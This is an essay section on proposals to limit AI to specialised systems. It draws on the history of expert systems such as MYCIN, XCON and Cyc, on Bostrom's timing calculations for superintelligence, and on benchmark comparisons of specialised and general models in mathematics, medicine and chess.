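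A service in this sense delivers a particular result within limits on time and resources. A company that needed a new pump might use one service to propose designs, another to simulate them, and others to estimate the cost and check the safety rules. An engineer would compare the results and choose. None of the services would need the goal of getting the pump built, or any memory of the job afterwards. If the company needed something that no service offered, it could use services that develop new AI systems. The collection could grow until it covered every kind of task, which is why Drexler called it comprehensive. AI could also speed up its own development as services automated more of the engineering, without any single system rewriting itself.

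Drexler therefore gives up the general agent without giving up any capability. Once the services covered nearly all cognitive work, the collection would be strong AI in the sense used here, and it could put as many people out of work as a general agent could. The difference would be who set the goals, provided that the services stayed bounded as their makers improved them. Drexler was forecasting more than proposing a prohibition. He argued that people could get the benefits of advanced AI without a general agent, which is a reason not to build one but does not stop anyone who wants to.

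Aguirre cites Drexler's model as one way to build powerful tools that people can understand. He concedes that joining many parts might take more engineering than training one enormous network. But he thinks limits on computing power would make the modular design worth the extra work, because the enormous network would no longer be an option.

### Suleyman: superhuman within a field

Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind and by then chief executive of Microsoft AI, set out his proposal in the November 2025 essay *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*. He rejected the race to build an unlimited, highly autonomous AI. He wanted systems that far exceed people at particular problems and remain under human control. His main example was medicine, where he hoped for a system that could diagnose the full range of diseases better than any doctor. He also hoped that AI would help produce cheap clean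 energy.

Of the four, Suleyman's comes closest to what most people mean by specialised AI. A superhuman diagnostic system is still specialised, because it can't do unrelated work such as negotiating a contract. But Suleyman also wanted everyone to have an AI companion to help them learn and work, which would need broad abilities. His limits were also a company's description of its own aims. Microsoft could loosen them whenever a rival's more general product started to win customers, whereas governments would enforce the limits in Aguirre's plan.

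### What counts as specialised

| Proposal | What it gives up | What it keeps | Specialised in the strict sense? | Source of its knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aguirre | High autonomy, generality and intelligence in one system, unless it is proved safe | Any one or two of them | Some systems | Mostly learning from data |
| Bengio and colleagues | Goals, and nearly all action | Broad understanding | No | Learning from data, in the form of readable theories |
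| Drexler | The single general agent | Every capability, spread over many services | Each service, but not the whole | Mostly learning from data |
| Suleyman | Unlimited scope and high autonomy | Superhuman performance within fields | Mostly, apart from the companion | Learning from data |

None of the four calls for specialists to write rules by hand again. Scientist AI would restore one attraction of MYCIN, since a user could ask for the reasons behind an answer and then for the reasons behind those, much as a doctor could type WHY. But Scientist AI would have to come up with its own theories, rather than use rules written by specialists.

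The table also shows that "specialised" has come to cover much broader systems. Aguirre's rules would still allow general-purpose models. *Engineering the future*, a chapter of the same work on the Keep the Future Human website, suggests spending half of a computing budget on general training and the other half on making the model excellent in a narrow range of tasks. The narrow skill would then depend on nearly human-level general knowledge. That may well be a sensible design, because a self-driving car, for instance, has to cope with fallen trees and children in costume. But it weakens the original promise that a society could have the benefits of AI without building anything general.

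### Growth forgone

Bengio and colleagues cite an estimate by Stuart Russell that human-level AI would be worth about 10 quadrillion dollars today, counting all its future benefits. That is about a hundred times what the world economy produces in a year. A ban on human-level AI would cost less than this, because specialised systems could earn part of the same money.

The size of that part is very uncertain. Aguirre quotes Michael Webb, an economist who used to work at DeepMind, who thought that models no larger than GPT-4 could power "20 or 30 years of incredible economic growth" if people kept refining them. This was an informal guess about a general-purpose model, so it supports stopping at the general models of 2023 but does not show that an economy could manage with narrow ones.

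Growth may also be a poor reason to accept a risk of extinction. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) summarises work by the economist Charles Jones on how long a society should run an AI that speeds up growth but has a fixed chance each year of killing everyone. The answer depends heavily on how quickly extra wealth becomes less valuable. A family's second car usually improves life less than its first, and a tenth hardly at all. If most wealth is like that, people who are already comfortable should switch the AI off early, since they would be risking their lives for luxuries. Jones found that they should tolerate much more risk if the AI also reduces mortality. Extra years of life do not lose their value in the same way, so delaying cures does more harm than forgoing income.

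### Cures delayed

Bostrom's paper is mainly about those cures. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, and without a radical change in medicine everyone now alive will die.

He counts only the interests of people who already exist. He assumes that without superintelligence they have 40 years left on average. With it, he supposes, medicine could hold everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 per cent, which gives a life expectancy of roughly 1/0.0007, or 1,400 years. If launching superintelligence has a probability x of killing everyone immediately, launching it still raises life expectancy as long as

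(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40.

That is true for any x below about 97 per cent.

Nearly all the strength of this argument comes from the 1,400-year figure. Bostrom also considers a case in which ageing is hard to treat and superintelligence raises remaining life expectancy only from 40 years to 60. The limit then falls from 97 per cent to 1 − 40/60, or 33 per cent, which is still far more risk than most people would accept from any other technology.

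A society can also wait while researchers make the launch safer, and Bostrom models that choice too. Waiting another year is worthwhile if safety work raises the chance of success by a larger proportion than the share of people who would die that year. Suppose the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by a tenth each year. After nine years it is about 19 per cent. A tenth year would cut it to about 17 per cent, raising the chance of success by about 2.4 per cent in relative terms. If people die at a constant rate and have 40 years left on average, 2.5 per cent of them die each year, so the tenth year is not worth the wait. Bostrom's results are similar. Most of his best delays are under ten years, and they grow when people care less about the distant future. In many cases he would move quickly to the point where superintelligence is possible, then pause briefly before using it fully.

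The constant death rate makes short delays look more harmful than they are. At 170,000 deaths a day, the world loses only about 0.75 per cent of its population a year, because so many people are young. At that rate, the wait in the same example would be about twenty years. The right figure would be somewhere between this and the earlier one, since the people now alive will die at a higher rate as they grow older.

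Other objections concern whose interests count. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, calls *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Bostrom's calculation also gives no weight to the future generations that extinction would prevent from existing. In 2003 he himself showed that even very long delays can be worthwhile if future generations count and the delays lower the risk of extinction. He opens the online version of the paper by warning that the best date overall depends on important factors he left out. In a discussion of the paper on LessWrong, one commenter agreed that people's wish for their children to have happy lives favours waiting, but pointed out that a similar wish for their parents favours hurrying.

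Keep the Future Human concedes that without AGI it will take longer to cure all diseases, and calls this "a real cost". It argues that humanity can wait until AGI is safe and "almost everyone will still get to reap the rewards". That is plausible if "everyone" includes people not yet born, but much less plausible for people alive today. At the current rate, about 600 million people would die during a ten-year delay, many of them old or ill people who had hoped for those cures. Someone who cares equally about all generations can accept the delay for a large enough reduction in risk, but a 75-year-old who cares mainly about people already alive may reasonably refuse.

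Both sides also need to say what specialised AI would achieve in the meantime. Bostrom's basic formula gives people 40 more years of life without superintelligence, on the assumption that medicine hardly improves. If specialised systems raised that figure to 80, the acceptable risk would fall only from 97 to 94 per cent. At 700 years, it would be 50 per cent. Bostrom explores cases in which people live longer without advanced AI, and he accepts that large gains could delay the best launch date by a long time. To change his answer much, specialised systems would probably have to slow ageing itself rather than provide better drugs for one disease after another, because a patient who survives cancer at 80 still faces the other health risks of old age.

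## What happened when the field relied on expert systems

No society has ever decided to stop at specialised AI, but from 1973 until the mid-1990s the field came close to doing so without anyone planning it. Most funders had little patience for work on general intelligence, and companies spent heavily on programs that each did one narrow job. This period is the closest there has been to a test of the proposal to make do with increasingly complex expert systems.

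### Lighthill's advice to specialise

In the early 1970s Britain's Science Research Council was receiving more and more requests to fund AI research, and the Edinburgh group wanted it to buy an American computer. The council asked James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician known for his work on fluids, for an outsider's view. He spent two months reading and talking to researchers, and the council published his survey alongside specialists' comments as the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973).

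Lighthill sorted AI research into three categories. Category A, advanced automation, covered machines that take over a specific job, such as reading typed characters or working out the structure of a chemical. Category C covered computer models of the brain and of human psychology. Category B, which was mostly "building robots", was supposed to connect the two. By robots he meant programs and machines that imitated human abilities without doing useful work, for example by stacking blocks on an imaginary table. He thought A and C had some respectable achievements but B had failed, and that AI was therefore hardly a single field.

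Lighthill's main technical reason was what he called the combinatorial explosion. A program searching for the best plan has to choose among possible sequences of steps, and the number of sequences multiplies with every step. With ten options at each step, there are 100,000 possible five-step plans and a million billion possible fifteen-step plans. The programs that succeeded used detailed knowledge of their field to skip most of the possibilities, and Lighthill praised DENDRAL, the Stanford chemistry program, as an excellent example. The best chess programs played only as well as experienced amateurs in an English county club, and he gave most of the credit for that to the people who had written down what makes a position good.

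Lighthill found the evidence "wholly discouraging about general-purpose programs". He reported that most people who had studied the work thought it unrealistic to expect a highly general system that could learn from a large body of knowledge in the twentieth century, and they were right. He was less accurate about one specialised task, handwriting recognition, which he thought looked completely out of reach for machines. By the late 1990s neural networks were reading handwritten cheques for American banks.

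Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at Sussex, replied in the same volume that B should stand for basic research, which aimed to find the general principles behind intelligent behaviour. He doubted that the other two categories could flourish without it. The American computer scientist John McCarthy pointed out in his *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* that Lighthill claimed no prior familiarity with the field and named many authors but cited no specific papers.

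Lighthill made no costed recommendations, but Britain's academic establishment, including the council, lost confidence in AI for almost a decade. Research continued on a small scale, and nobody tried to launch another major programme until 1982. In the United States, the Pentagon's research agency also became less willing to pay for open-ended AI research in the 1970s. Work on general AI depended almost entirely on public money at the time, so funders slowed it considerably without any law against it.

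### MYCIN's test against doctors

Expert systems seemed to prove Lighthill right about specialised knowledge. *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) tested the expert system MYCIN on ten difficult cases of meningitis. A doctor who did not know how the program worked chose the patients from hospital records. MYCIN, five specialists on the Stanford faculty, a research fellow, a junior doctor and a medical student each prescribed drugs from the same written summaries. Including the treatment the patient had actually received, there were ten prescriptions per case.

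Eight outside experts on meningitis then judged all 100 prescriptions. They did not know who had written each one, or that one prescriber was a computer program. Each prescriber received 80 ratings, one from each judge for each case.

| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable" | Cases accepted by most judges | Cases where the drugs missed a treatable cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 65% | 7 of 10 | 0 |
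| Research fellow | 60% | 5 of 10 | 1 |
| Doctors who treated the patients | 57.5% | 7 of 10 | 0 |
| Five faculty specialists, on average | 55.5% | 4.4 of 10 | 0.4 |
| Junior doctor | 45% | 3 of 10 | 1 |
| Medical student | 30% | 1 of 10 | 3 |

MYCIN came first, but it beat the best faculty specialist by only 52 ratings to 50, a difference that means little with ten cases. The judges also disagreed, which lowered every score. In one case, four of them prescribed penicillin alone, as MYCIN did, while four others added a second drug and rejected MYCIN's choice. MYCIN appears to have chosen drugs for meningitis about as well as specialists did and much better than a student. It worked from summaries that a person had prepared, so the test did not cover examining the patient or deciding which findings to record.

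Despite this result, doctors never used MYCIN in routine care. Its builders planned a trial on hospital wards but never ran one. *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems* gives mostly mundane reasons. A doctor would have had to find a free terminal, log on and answer a long series of questions, often by retyping laboratory results that were already on another Stanford computer. When the machine was busy, a consultation could take half an hour to an hour. Most doctors were also satisfied with how they already chose antibiotics, even though there was evidence that they often chose badly.

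The same group fixed many of these problems in ONCOCIN, which helped doctors at Stanford's cancer clinic manage chemotherapy from 1981. It took five to seven minutes to use and replaced a form that doctors would otherwise have filled in by hand. Chemotherapy also suited the program because the clinic's treatment plans were already written down in detail. MYCIN's good advice had not been enough to get it used, but the obstacles had more to do with computers and habits than with the limits of rules.

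### XCON at Digital Equipment

The most famous commercial success was XCON, originally called R1. Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) let its customers choose from so many components that most of the computers it sold were one of a kind. For each order, somebody had to check that the parts would work together, add whatever was missing and decide where everything went. XCON used rules to do this work, one of which helped determine whether a particular disc drive could go into a cabinet.

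According to Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, DEC tried to write a conventional program to configure orders and failed, so it turned to the computer scientist John McDermott. By 1986 his system, XCON, had processed 80,000 orders with 95 to 98 per cent accuracy. Middlesex University puts the savings at $25 million a year, while a University of Auckland page reports that DEC claimed about $40 million. Both figures are second-hand, so they are better evidence that DEC thought XCON was worth a great deal of money than of how much it saved.

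XCON had several advantages over MYCIN. DEC made the components itself, so it could in principle list them all. It could also order its staff to use the program, and a mistake usually led to a late delivery rather than a death. But DEC's catalogue kept changing. Wright (1993) reports estimates of as many as 6,000 rules and cites DEC's estimate that 40 to 50 per cent of the system's product knowledge changed each year. If the same share of the rules had to change, DEC's engineers were revising 2,400 to 3,000 rules a year, or about ten to twelve every working day.

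### Where the method broke down

Getting knowledge out of experts was slow. MYCIN's engineers went through real patients' cases with specialists one by one, asking how they had reached each decision. The engineers turned the answers into rules and tried the program on more patients. When it made a mistake, the specialists might notice a condition they had been applying without mentioning it, and the engineers would amend the rules. Between 1975 and 1978, while the group was also doing other research, MYCIN gained only about two rules a week. At that pace, the group would have needed sixty years to write as many rules as XCON had.

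The program's coverage was also uneven. It had the names of 120 organisms, but according to *Major Lessons from This Work*, its rules explicitly linked only 25 of them to evidence. When two of the specialists were leaving Stanford, the group had no easy way to extend the rules to other infections.

Expert systems were also brittle, meaning they worked well inside their field and failed badly just outside it. McCarthy gave an example in 1984. If a doctor told MYCIN that a patient had cholera bacteria in the intestines, it would recommend two weeks of an antibiotic and nothing else. The drug would kill the bacteria, but the patient would die of dehydration long before finishing the course. Any doctor knows that cholera patients need fluids first, but MYCIN had no rule about it because it was built to choose drugs.

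MYCIN had no rules about where its competence ended, so it printed bad advice in the same format as good advice. A human specialist can usually tell when a problem is beyond their expertise, and will ask a colleague. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, observed that programs built for one task often contain no statement of the limits of their knowledge. Patrick Winston, a former president of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, told Scientific American that if such a program recommended a barrel of penicillin by mistake, it would have no way of detecting that this was absurd.

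The builders could add a rule about fluids or a maximum dose, but each new rule covers only the error that prompted it. MYCIN's builders concluded that their method suited a "closed world", a problem with a limited vocabulary and a scope narrow enough for a team to cover in a reasonable time. A parts catalogue fits that description much better than medicine does.

Maintenance became harder as the rule base grew. Suppose DEC replaced a power supply with a smaller one. Rules about which cabinet to use, how many disc drives would fit and which cables to add might all depend on the old one, and an engineer would have to find and correct each of them without breaking any others. Among n rules, there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs that might interact, which is 19,900 pairs for 200 rules and about 18 million for 6,000. Most pairs never interact, but anyone changing a rule has to know which other rules it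 affects.

DEC developed a new rule language, RIME, to make XCON easier to change. MYCIN's builders stopped updating their program in 1978. Within five years, new antibiotics called third-generation cephalosporins had changed how doctors treated several common infections, and MYCIN's advice was out of date.

Better tools could ease the maintenance problem, and a field with good written procedures largely avoided the slow interviews. Brittleness was the hardest problem to fix because the systems lacked everyday knowledge rather than specialist knowledge. They were missing facts that an ordinary adult knows, such as that a barrel is too much, and the number of such facts has no obvious limit.

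### The collapse of the market

In the mid-1980s few buyers worried about these limits. Edward Feigenbaum, who had led the work on DENDRAL, was the best-known advocate of expert systems. *The Rise of the Expert Company* (Feigenbaum, 1988) described users as varied as a Japanese life insurer, a steelmaker and the chemical company Du Pont. Companies bought special computers to run the programs, often paying tens of thousands of dollars for each. By 1987 ordinary workstations could do the same work for much less money, and the makers of the special machines were soon in financial trouble. Symbolics, the largest of them, went bankrupt in 1993.

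In *Early Expert-Systems*, Gill (1995) investigated what had become of the first commercial expert systems. He drew his sample from a 1987 catalogue and traced the systems by telephone. By 1992, most had fallen into disuse or been abandoned, while about a third were still thriving. Forecasters had expected the market for expert systems to reach $4 billion, but it reached about a tenth of that.

Gill found that many of the systems were abandoned because the intended users had not accepted them, the developers had left the company, nobody had planned for maintenance, or managers had moved on to other priorities. Most had not failed technically or cost more than they were worth. Better management could fix some of these problems, so they are weaker evidence against relying on specialised systems than they may seem. But they are also connected with the method, because if only the original developers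 understand how thousands of rules fit together, a company can lose its system when they resign.

It is hard to know how bad a survival rate of one third was without a similar figure for ordinary business software of the same age. *A Survey of Operational Expert Systems in Business (1980–1993)* found published records of 440 systems in use, many of which had cut the time tasks took from days to hours or even seconds. That count favours successes, because companies rarely publish articles about programs they have abandoned. Another survey, *The use of expert systems in business transformation*, found that organisations in Britain made very little use of the technology and often limited it to routine work.

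People mostly stopped calling the surviving expert systems AI. Banks still use rules to screen loan applications, and tax software applies thousands of rules written by accountants and programmers. Software Memories' *AI memories* notes that the core of an expert system was what the industry now calls a rules engine. Bobrow and colleagues observed in 1986 that the boundary between expert systems and ordinary software was blurred, since even a payroll program contains expert knowledge of accounting and taxes. The literal proposal therefore partly worked. Hand-written rules have lasted in fields with clear boundaries and written regulations, but these fields cover only a small part of what people want from AI.

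### Cyc, or common sense by hand

Douglas Lenat, an American computer scientist, thought that the straightforward cure for brittleness was to give programs the knowledge that everyone has. He liked to describe a program for diagnosing skin diseases that was given a description of a rusty old car and concluded that it had measles. Nobody had told the program that cars do not have skin. In 1984 he began to write such knowledge down, in a project called Cyc at a research consortium in Texas. The project later became a company, Cycorp.

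Cyc's engineers wrote assertions in a formal language based on logic. They might state that people who buy something then own it, that dead people do not buy things, or that a person cannot be in two places at once. Contradictions soon appeared, such as between the assertions that Dracula is a vampire and that vampires do not exist. The engineers therefore divided the assertions into contexts, so that Dracula could be a vampire in a novel but not in the real world.

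Adding knowledge also produced new kinds of mistakes. In one well-known case, Cyc processed a story about a man called Fred shaving with an electric razor. Cyc's knowledge base included the rule that people have no electrical parts, but the system treated "Fred while shaving" as a single thing that included the razor. It then output a question about whether Fred was still a person while he shaved.

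In 1986 Lenat estimated that Cyc would need about 250,000 rules and 350 person-years of work. He hoped that by the mid-1990s it would contain enough knowledge to learn most of the rest by reading. It never did so on a large scale, and engineers kept writing assertions by hand. Lenat worked on Cyc until he died in 2023. A later estimate put the total at about 30 million assertions, 2,000 person-years of work and $200 million. That is 120 times as many entries as he had planned, although the later figure includes simple facts as well as rules.

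Cycorp did find customers, including the Cleveland Clinic, which used Cyc to help medical researchers find suitable patients in its records. But for each customer, engineers had to add detailed knowledge of the field, much as they would for an ordinary expert system. In the early 2000s Cycorp and two other teams each spent four months encoding about 70 pages of a chemistry textbook so that their programs could answer examination questions. The work cost around $10,000 a page, and Cycorp's program came last despite its huge store of common-sense knowledge.

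Lenat had expected the work on Cyc to get easier as the project grew, but there was little sign of this. Nobody can rule out that Cyc was too small, and that it would have succeeded with 300 million assertions instead of 30 million. Large language models have since learned much of the same everyday knowledge from text, without anyone writing it down as rules.

Lenat meant Cyc to correct a fault in specialised programs by building a system with common sense about everything. If narrow systems fail because they lack general knowledge, people trying to improve them have a good reason to make them less narrow.

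### Three governments chase the same goal

While companies were buying expert systems for narrow jobs, governments had larger ambitions. In 1981 Japan announced that it would develop a "fifth generation" of computers. These machines would draw conclusions from logical rules quickly, hold vast amounts of knowledge and talk with people in ordinary language. The project began in 1982 and cost about $400 million over ten years.

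The plan alarmed Japan's competitors. In 1983 Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck published *The Fifth Generation*, which warned that the United States might lose its lead in computing. The same year, the Pentagon's research agency launched the Strategic Computing Initiative, on which it spent about $1 billion over the following decade. The agency wanted to develop a driverless army vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help admirals manage battles. Britain, where AI had been out of favour since the Lighthill report, also started the Alvey Programme in 1983. The government and industry shared its cost of about £350 million, and research on "intelligent knowledge-based systems" was a main part of the programme.

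None of the three programmes came close to building a machine with general abilities. The Japanese engineers built fast parallel computers for logic, but ordinary computers improved so quickly that hardly anyone wanted them, and in 1992 the project gave its software away. The American vehicle could follow a road at low speed. A new manager at the Pentagon's agency cut AI funding sharply from 1987 because he thought expert systems had little more to offer. The British government did not renew Alvey on the same scale.

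Once again, the broader goals were not met, but the American money did produce valuable specialised tools. During the Gulf crisis of 1990 and 1991, the armed forces used a program called DART to plan the transport of troops and supplies, and officials later claimed that it had repaid decades of spending on AI.

Kulikowski (2019), in *Beginnings of Artificial Intelligence in Medicine (AIM)*, writes that AI has survived several "winters", periods when interest and funding fall sharply. Governments started the programmes that preceded these winters when they feared a rival's success, and cut funding when the technology disappointed them. They did not base either decision on whether general AI would be desirable. The rival also turned out to be much less of a threat than they had supposed.

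### How the goal of general AI returned

Some researchers never gave up on human-level AI. From 1983, Allen Newell and his colleagues developed Soar, a program meant to use a single set of mechanisms for every kind of thinking. But by the 1990s, many in the field avoided talking about human-level intelligence because earlier promises had embarrassed them. They described their work as machine learning, speech recognition or planning, and judged it by results on particular tasks.

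In the 2000s a small group revived the old goal under a new name. Shane Legg suggested "artificial general intelligence" to the researcher Ben Goertzel, for whom he had once worked, as the title of a book about machines with broad abilities. The book appeared in 2007, and the first conference on AGI took place in Memphis in 2008. In 2010 Legg founded DeepMind with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman. The goal had survived the disappointment because it needed only a few people who believed in it and computers that anyone could buy.

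Neural networks made strong AI look like a realistic goal again. A few researchers had kept studying them throughout the boom in expert systems, with much less money and attention. One of them, Geoffrey Hinton, took his doctorate at Edinburgh in the 1970s under Christopher Longuet-Higgins, one of the specialists who had commented on Lighthill's survey. Hinton did most of his later work in North America. In 1986 he and two colleagues published an influential paper on backpropagation, a method for calculating how to change each weight in a network to reduce its errors. Developers still use it to train large language models.

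### A retreat without a decision

Funders gave up on general AI because they expected little from it, so the field's retreat to expert systems was not what AI Impacts calls a "resisted temptation". Because nobody had a working general system, the episode cannot show whether people who knew how to build strong AI would keep a promise not to build it.

The period when the field relied on expert systems is also weak evidence that a modern society could manage comfortably without strong AI. Economies grew throughout the period, but no country was going without strong AI while its neighbours had it.

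The episode shows how quickly a retreat of this kind can end. Britain had neglected AI for almost a decade, but one announcement from Tokyo changed its policy within two years. No law or treaty prevented the change, and few scientists thought the work was wrong. Restraint based on disappointment lasts only until the next promising result. Fear could sustain restraint for longer, because each promising result would make the danger seem closer, but each result would also increase the reward for anyone who abandoned the restraint.

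Lighthill's categories also show how a rule against general-purpose AI could target the wrong research. He advised supporting specialised automation and models of the brain, and being sceptical of attempts to build general-purpose programs, his category B. Neural networks belonged to category C, models of the brain, and he thought even the more speculative work on them might be valuable. If Britain had turned his advice into a ban on category B in 1973, it would have stopped researchers from programming simulated robots to stack blocks but left alone the research that led to today's general-purpose models.

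## Whether specialised systems can replace general ones and stay specialised

Specialised systems that learn from data have better prospects than expert systems had, because nobody has to write their rules. But to replace strong AI they would have to do most jobs nearly as well as general systems can, and stay specialised for decades while companies kept trying to make them more useful.

### The bitter lesson

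The best-known argument for expecting general AI to win comes from Rich Sutton, a computer scientist who helped found the study of how machines learn by trial and error. In his two-page essay *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) looked back over seventy years of AI research and concluded that general methods that exploit computing power beat methods built on human knowledge of a field "by a large margin".

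He described the same sequence in several fields. Researchers build what they know into a program, which is satisfying and helps at first, but then progress levels off. Meanwhile computers get cheaper, and somebody overtakes them with a program that searches more possibilities or learns from more data. The program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. The same happened in Go about twenty years later. In speech recognition, programs that used knowledge of words, sounds and the human vocal tract lost to statistical methods in the 1970s, and neural networks containing even less human knowledge later did better than those.

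Sutton used "general" to describe the method, not the finished system. A program that learns chess by playing against itself uses a very general method but can only play chess. His essay is therefore a strong argument against going back to systems like MYCIN, but not against a neural network that only reads X-rays. People often cite it to support the bolder claim that a model trained on everything will beat a model trained for one job. Sutton's examples do not test that claim, because the winning systems in chess, Go and speech recognition were about as specialised as the ones they beat.

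The lesson also depends on computing power continuing to get cheaper. Sutton says that if available computation stayed constant, using human knowledge would be one of the only ways to improve a system. A cap on computing power like the one Aguirre proposes would deliberately create roughly that situation, making specialists' knowledge more valuable again.

### Mathematics, where a general model caught up

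The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a better test of the bolder claim. Each year, top school-age mathematicians from around the world try to solve six problems, worth seven points each, by writing full proofs in two sessions of four and a half hours. AI developers have tried the same problems with both specialised and general systems.

| Year | System | Kind of system | Score out of 42 |
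|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 (Google DeepMind) | Built for mathematics | 28 |
| 2025 | Gemini Deep Think (Google DeepMind) | General model with extra mathematical training | 35 |
| 2026 | dots-note-3.0 (Xiaohongshu) | Language model | 42 |
| 2026 | Celia (Huawei) | Few details published | 42 |

AlphaProof works in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) describes how a version of the company's general model, Gemini, first translated about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean. AlphaProof then searched for a proof or disproof of each one. It trained on each proof that Lean confirmed, which helped it solve harder problems. AlphaGeometry 2 combined a language model with a fast program for deducing facts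 about diagrams.

AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 together solved four of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, one point short of a gold medal. People first had to translate the problems into formal language. AlphaGeometry 2 then solved the geometry problem in 19 seconds, but AlphaProof took up to three days on some of the others.

A year later, Gemini Deep Think read the official problems in ordinary language and solved five of them within the students' time limit (Luong and Lockhart 2025, *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*). An OpenAI model also scored 35 points. However, Google DeepMind had given this version of Gemini extra training in proving theorems, a collection of good solutions, and general hints on how to approach Olympiad problems. The benchmark *MathArena* (2025) tested models that it ranked among the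 best available, and they scored below 40 per cent on the same contest, compared with 83 per cent for Deep Think. So the gold medal probably owed a good deal to specialised preparation, even though the model itself was general.

In July 2026, dots-note-3.0 solved all six problems at the maths Olympiad. It comes from the Chinese social media company Xiaohongshu, known in English as RedNote, and is the lightest of a family of three models, according to Chen (2026), in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*. Huawei also announced a perfect score for its system Celia. Only seven of the 666 human contestants got full marks, according to The Straits Times' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (2026).

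The investor Deedy Das then gave the problems to four more systems, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Moonshot AI and the mathematics start-up Axiom Math, and reported 42 points for each. Those results are less certain because AI agents based on Claude graded the answers, whereas the contest's organisers graded Huawei's and Xiaohongshu's, as Jurnalul's *Premieră mondială* (2026) points out. Asharq Al-Awsat's *نموذجا ذكاء اصطناعي صينيان يحلّان مسائل أولمبياد الرياضيات بلا خطأ* (2026) notes that even for the two official results, the companies have not published enough to compare the models' size, computing power or number of attempts. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much of the training was specific to mathematics.

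These results count against the expectation that specialised systems would keep a large lead in mathematics. They do not show that specialisation had stopped helping, because the general models had an extra year or two of progress behind them and Google DeepMind did not publish a 2025 score for an improved AlphaProof. The 2024 systems were also not fully independent of general AI, since a general model prepared AlphaProof's training problems. AlphaProof still has one clear advantage, because a computer can verify its proofs completely, while a mathematician has to read a proof in ordinary language and might miss a mistake.

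### Medicine, where extra training still helps

Medicine is closer than mathematics to most of the work people want AI to do. In July 2025 Google published results for MedGemma, a version of its general language model Gemma 3 adapted to medicine. On MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in the style of American medical licensing examinations, the MedGemma model with 27 billion weights answered 87.7 per cent correctly, compared with 74.9 per cent for the Gemma 3 model of the same size.

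DeepSeek R1, a general model with about 25 times as many weights, scored up to three points more than MedGemma, but Google estimated that R1 cost about ten times as much to run. So medical training helped a lot at a given size, but a much larger general model could make up the difference. A hospital that wants to keep patients' records on its own computers might well prefer the smaller model.

Google built MedGemma from a general model, so MedGemma does not show that a hospital could manage without general AI. Bloomberg went further towards specialisation in 2023, when it trained a language model with 50 billion weights from scratch on text that was about half financial documents. Later that year GPT-4, which had no special financial training, did much better than Bloomberg's model at answering questions about companies' reports, though not at every financial task. GPT-4 probably used far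 more computing power, so this was not a fair comparison of the two kinds of training. But a bank choosing a product cares about how good the answers are, and the developer of a very large general model can spread its cost over customers in every industry.

An exam is also easier than work on a ward for both kinds of model because, as in MYCIN's trial, somebody has already chosen the relevant facts about the patient. A doctor on a ward might have to notice that a patient is confused because he has stopped taking his tablets, and that he stopped because he can no longer afford them. A system that knows only medicine may miss the reason he stopped.

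### Where specialised systems still lead

In a few fields, specialised systems far outperform general models. AlphaFold learned to predict a protein's shape from the sequence of its parts by training on about 170,000 structures that biologists had worked out in laboratories over decades. Google DeepMind's GraphCast learned from 39 years of weather records. In 2023 it produced a ten-day forecast in under a minute and beat the leading conventional forecast on about 90 per cent of the measures its developers compared. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, which makes that conventional forecast, put its own learned model into regular service in February 2025.

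Chess shows the widest gap between specialised and general systems. The free program Stockfish plays far better than any human. In August 2025 OpenAI's o3 won a tournament among general language models. Magnus Carlsen, the world's highest-rated player at over 2,800, estimated its rating at about 1,200, the level of a modest club player. Newer general models may play much better, but they would need an enormous improvement to beat Stockfish without running a chess program themselves.

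All three fields have a clear measure of success. A predicted protein shape can be compared with the laboratory's measurement, today's forecast can be compared with tomorrow's weather, and the rules of chess determine who has won. Training examples are also plentiful, because scientists have collected them for decades or because a program can easily generate them by playing itself. The input also contains nearly everything that matters. A chess program, for example, needs to know the position of the pieces but nothing about the opponent.

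General systems now seem to be the most competent at work that people do mainly in words. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark write that this is true of any particular domain, which is too strong given Stockfish and AlphaFold. Much of what supporters of specialised AI hope for involves both work that suits specialised systems and work done mainly in words. In drug development, designing a molecule that fits a protein has a fairly clear target, but deciding which disease to work on, recruiting patients for a trial and persuading a regulator do not, and each trial may take years to produce a single result.

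The two kinds of system also work well together. A general model can send a sequence to AlphaFold, read the result and suggest what to test next, as a biologist would. In a society that had given up general AI, a biologist would still have to do that work. Some of the best narrow tools would be as powerful as before, but they would be idle much of the time until someone was ready to use them.

### Making a narrow system out of a broad one

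If general models are better at most work done in words, perhaps engineers could keep the skills they want from a general model and remove the rest. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) studied how hard that would be in *On the creation of narrow AI*. They noted that the best coding models also know about Roman history and home cooking, and asked whether a developer could have trained the coding skill alone.

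Michaud and colleagues began with an artificial puzzle. A small neural network received a string of 64 random ones and zeros, and had to work out whether four of the positions contained an odd or an even number of ones, without being told which four. The researchers set four tasks of this kind, each with its own four positions, and added signals to the string to mark which task applied. When all four signals were on, the network had to work out whether all 16 positions together contained an odd or an even number of ones.

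Of 40 networks trained on the four small tasks and the large one, 27 learned the large task within two billion examples. None of the 40 networks trained on the large task alone did.

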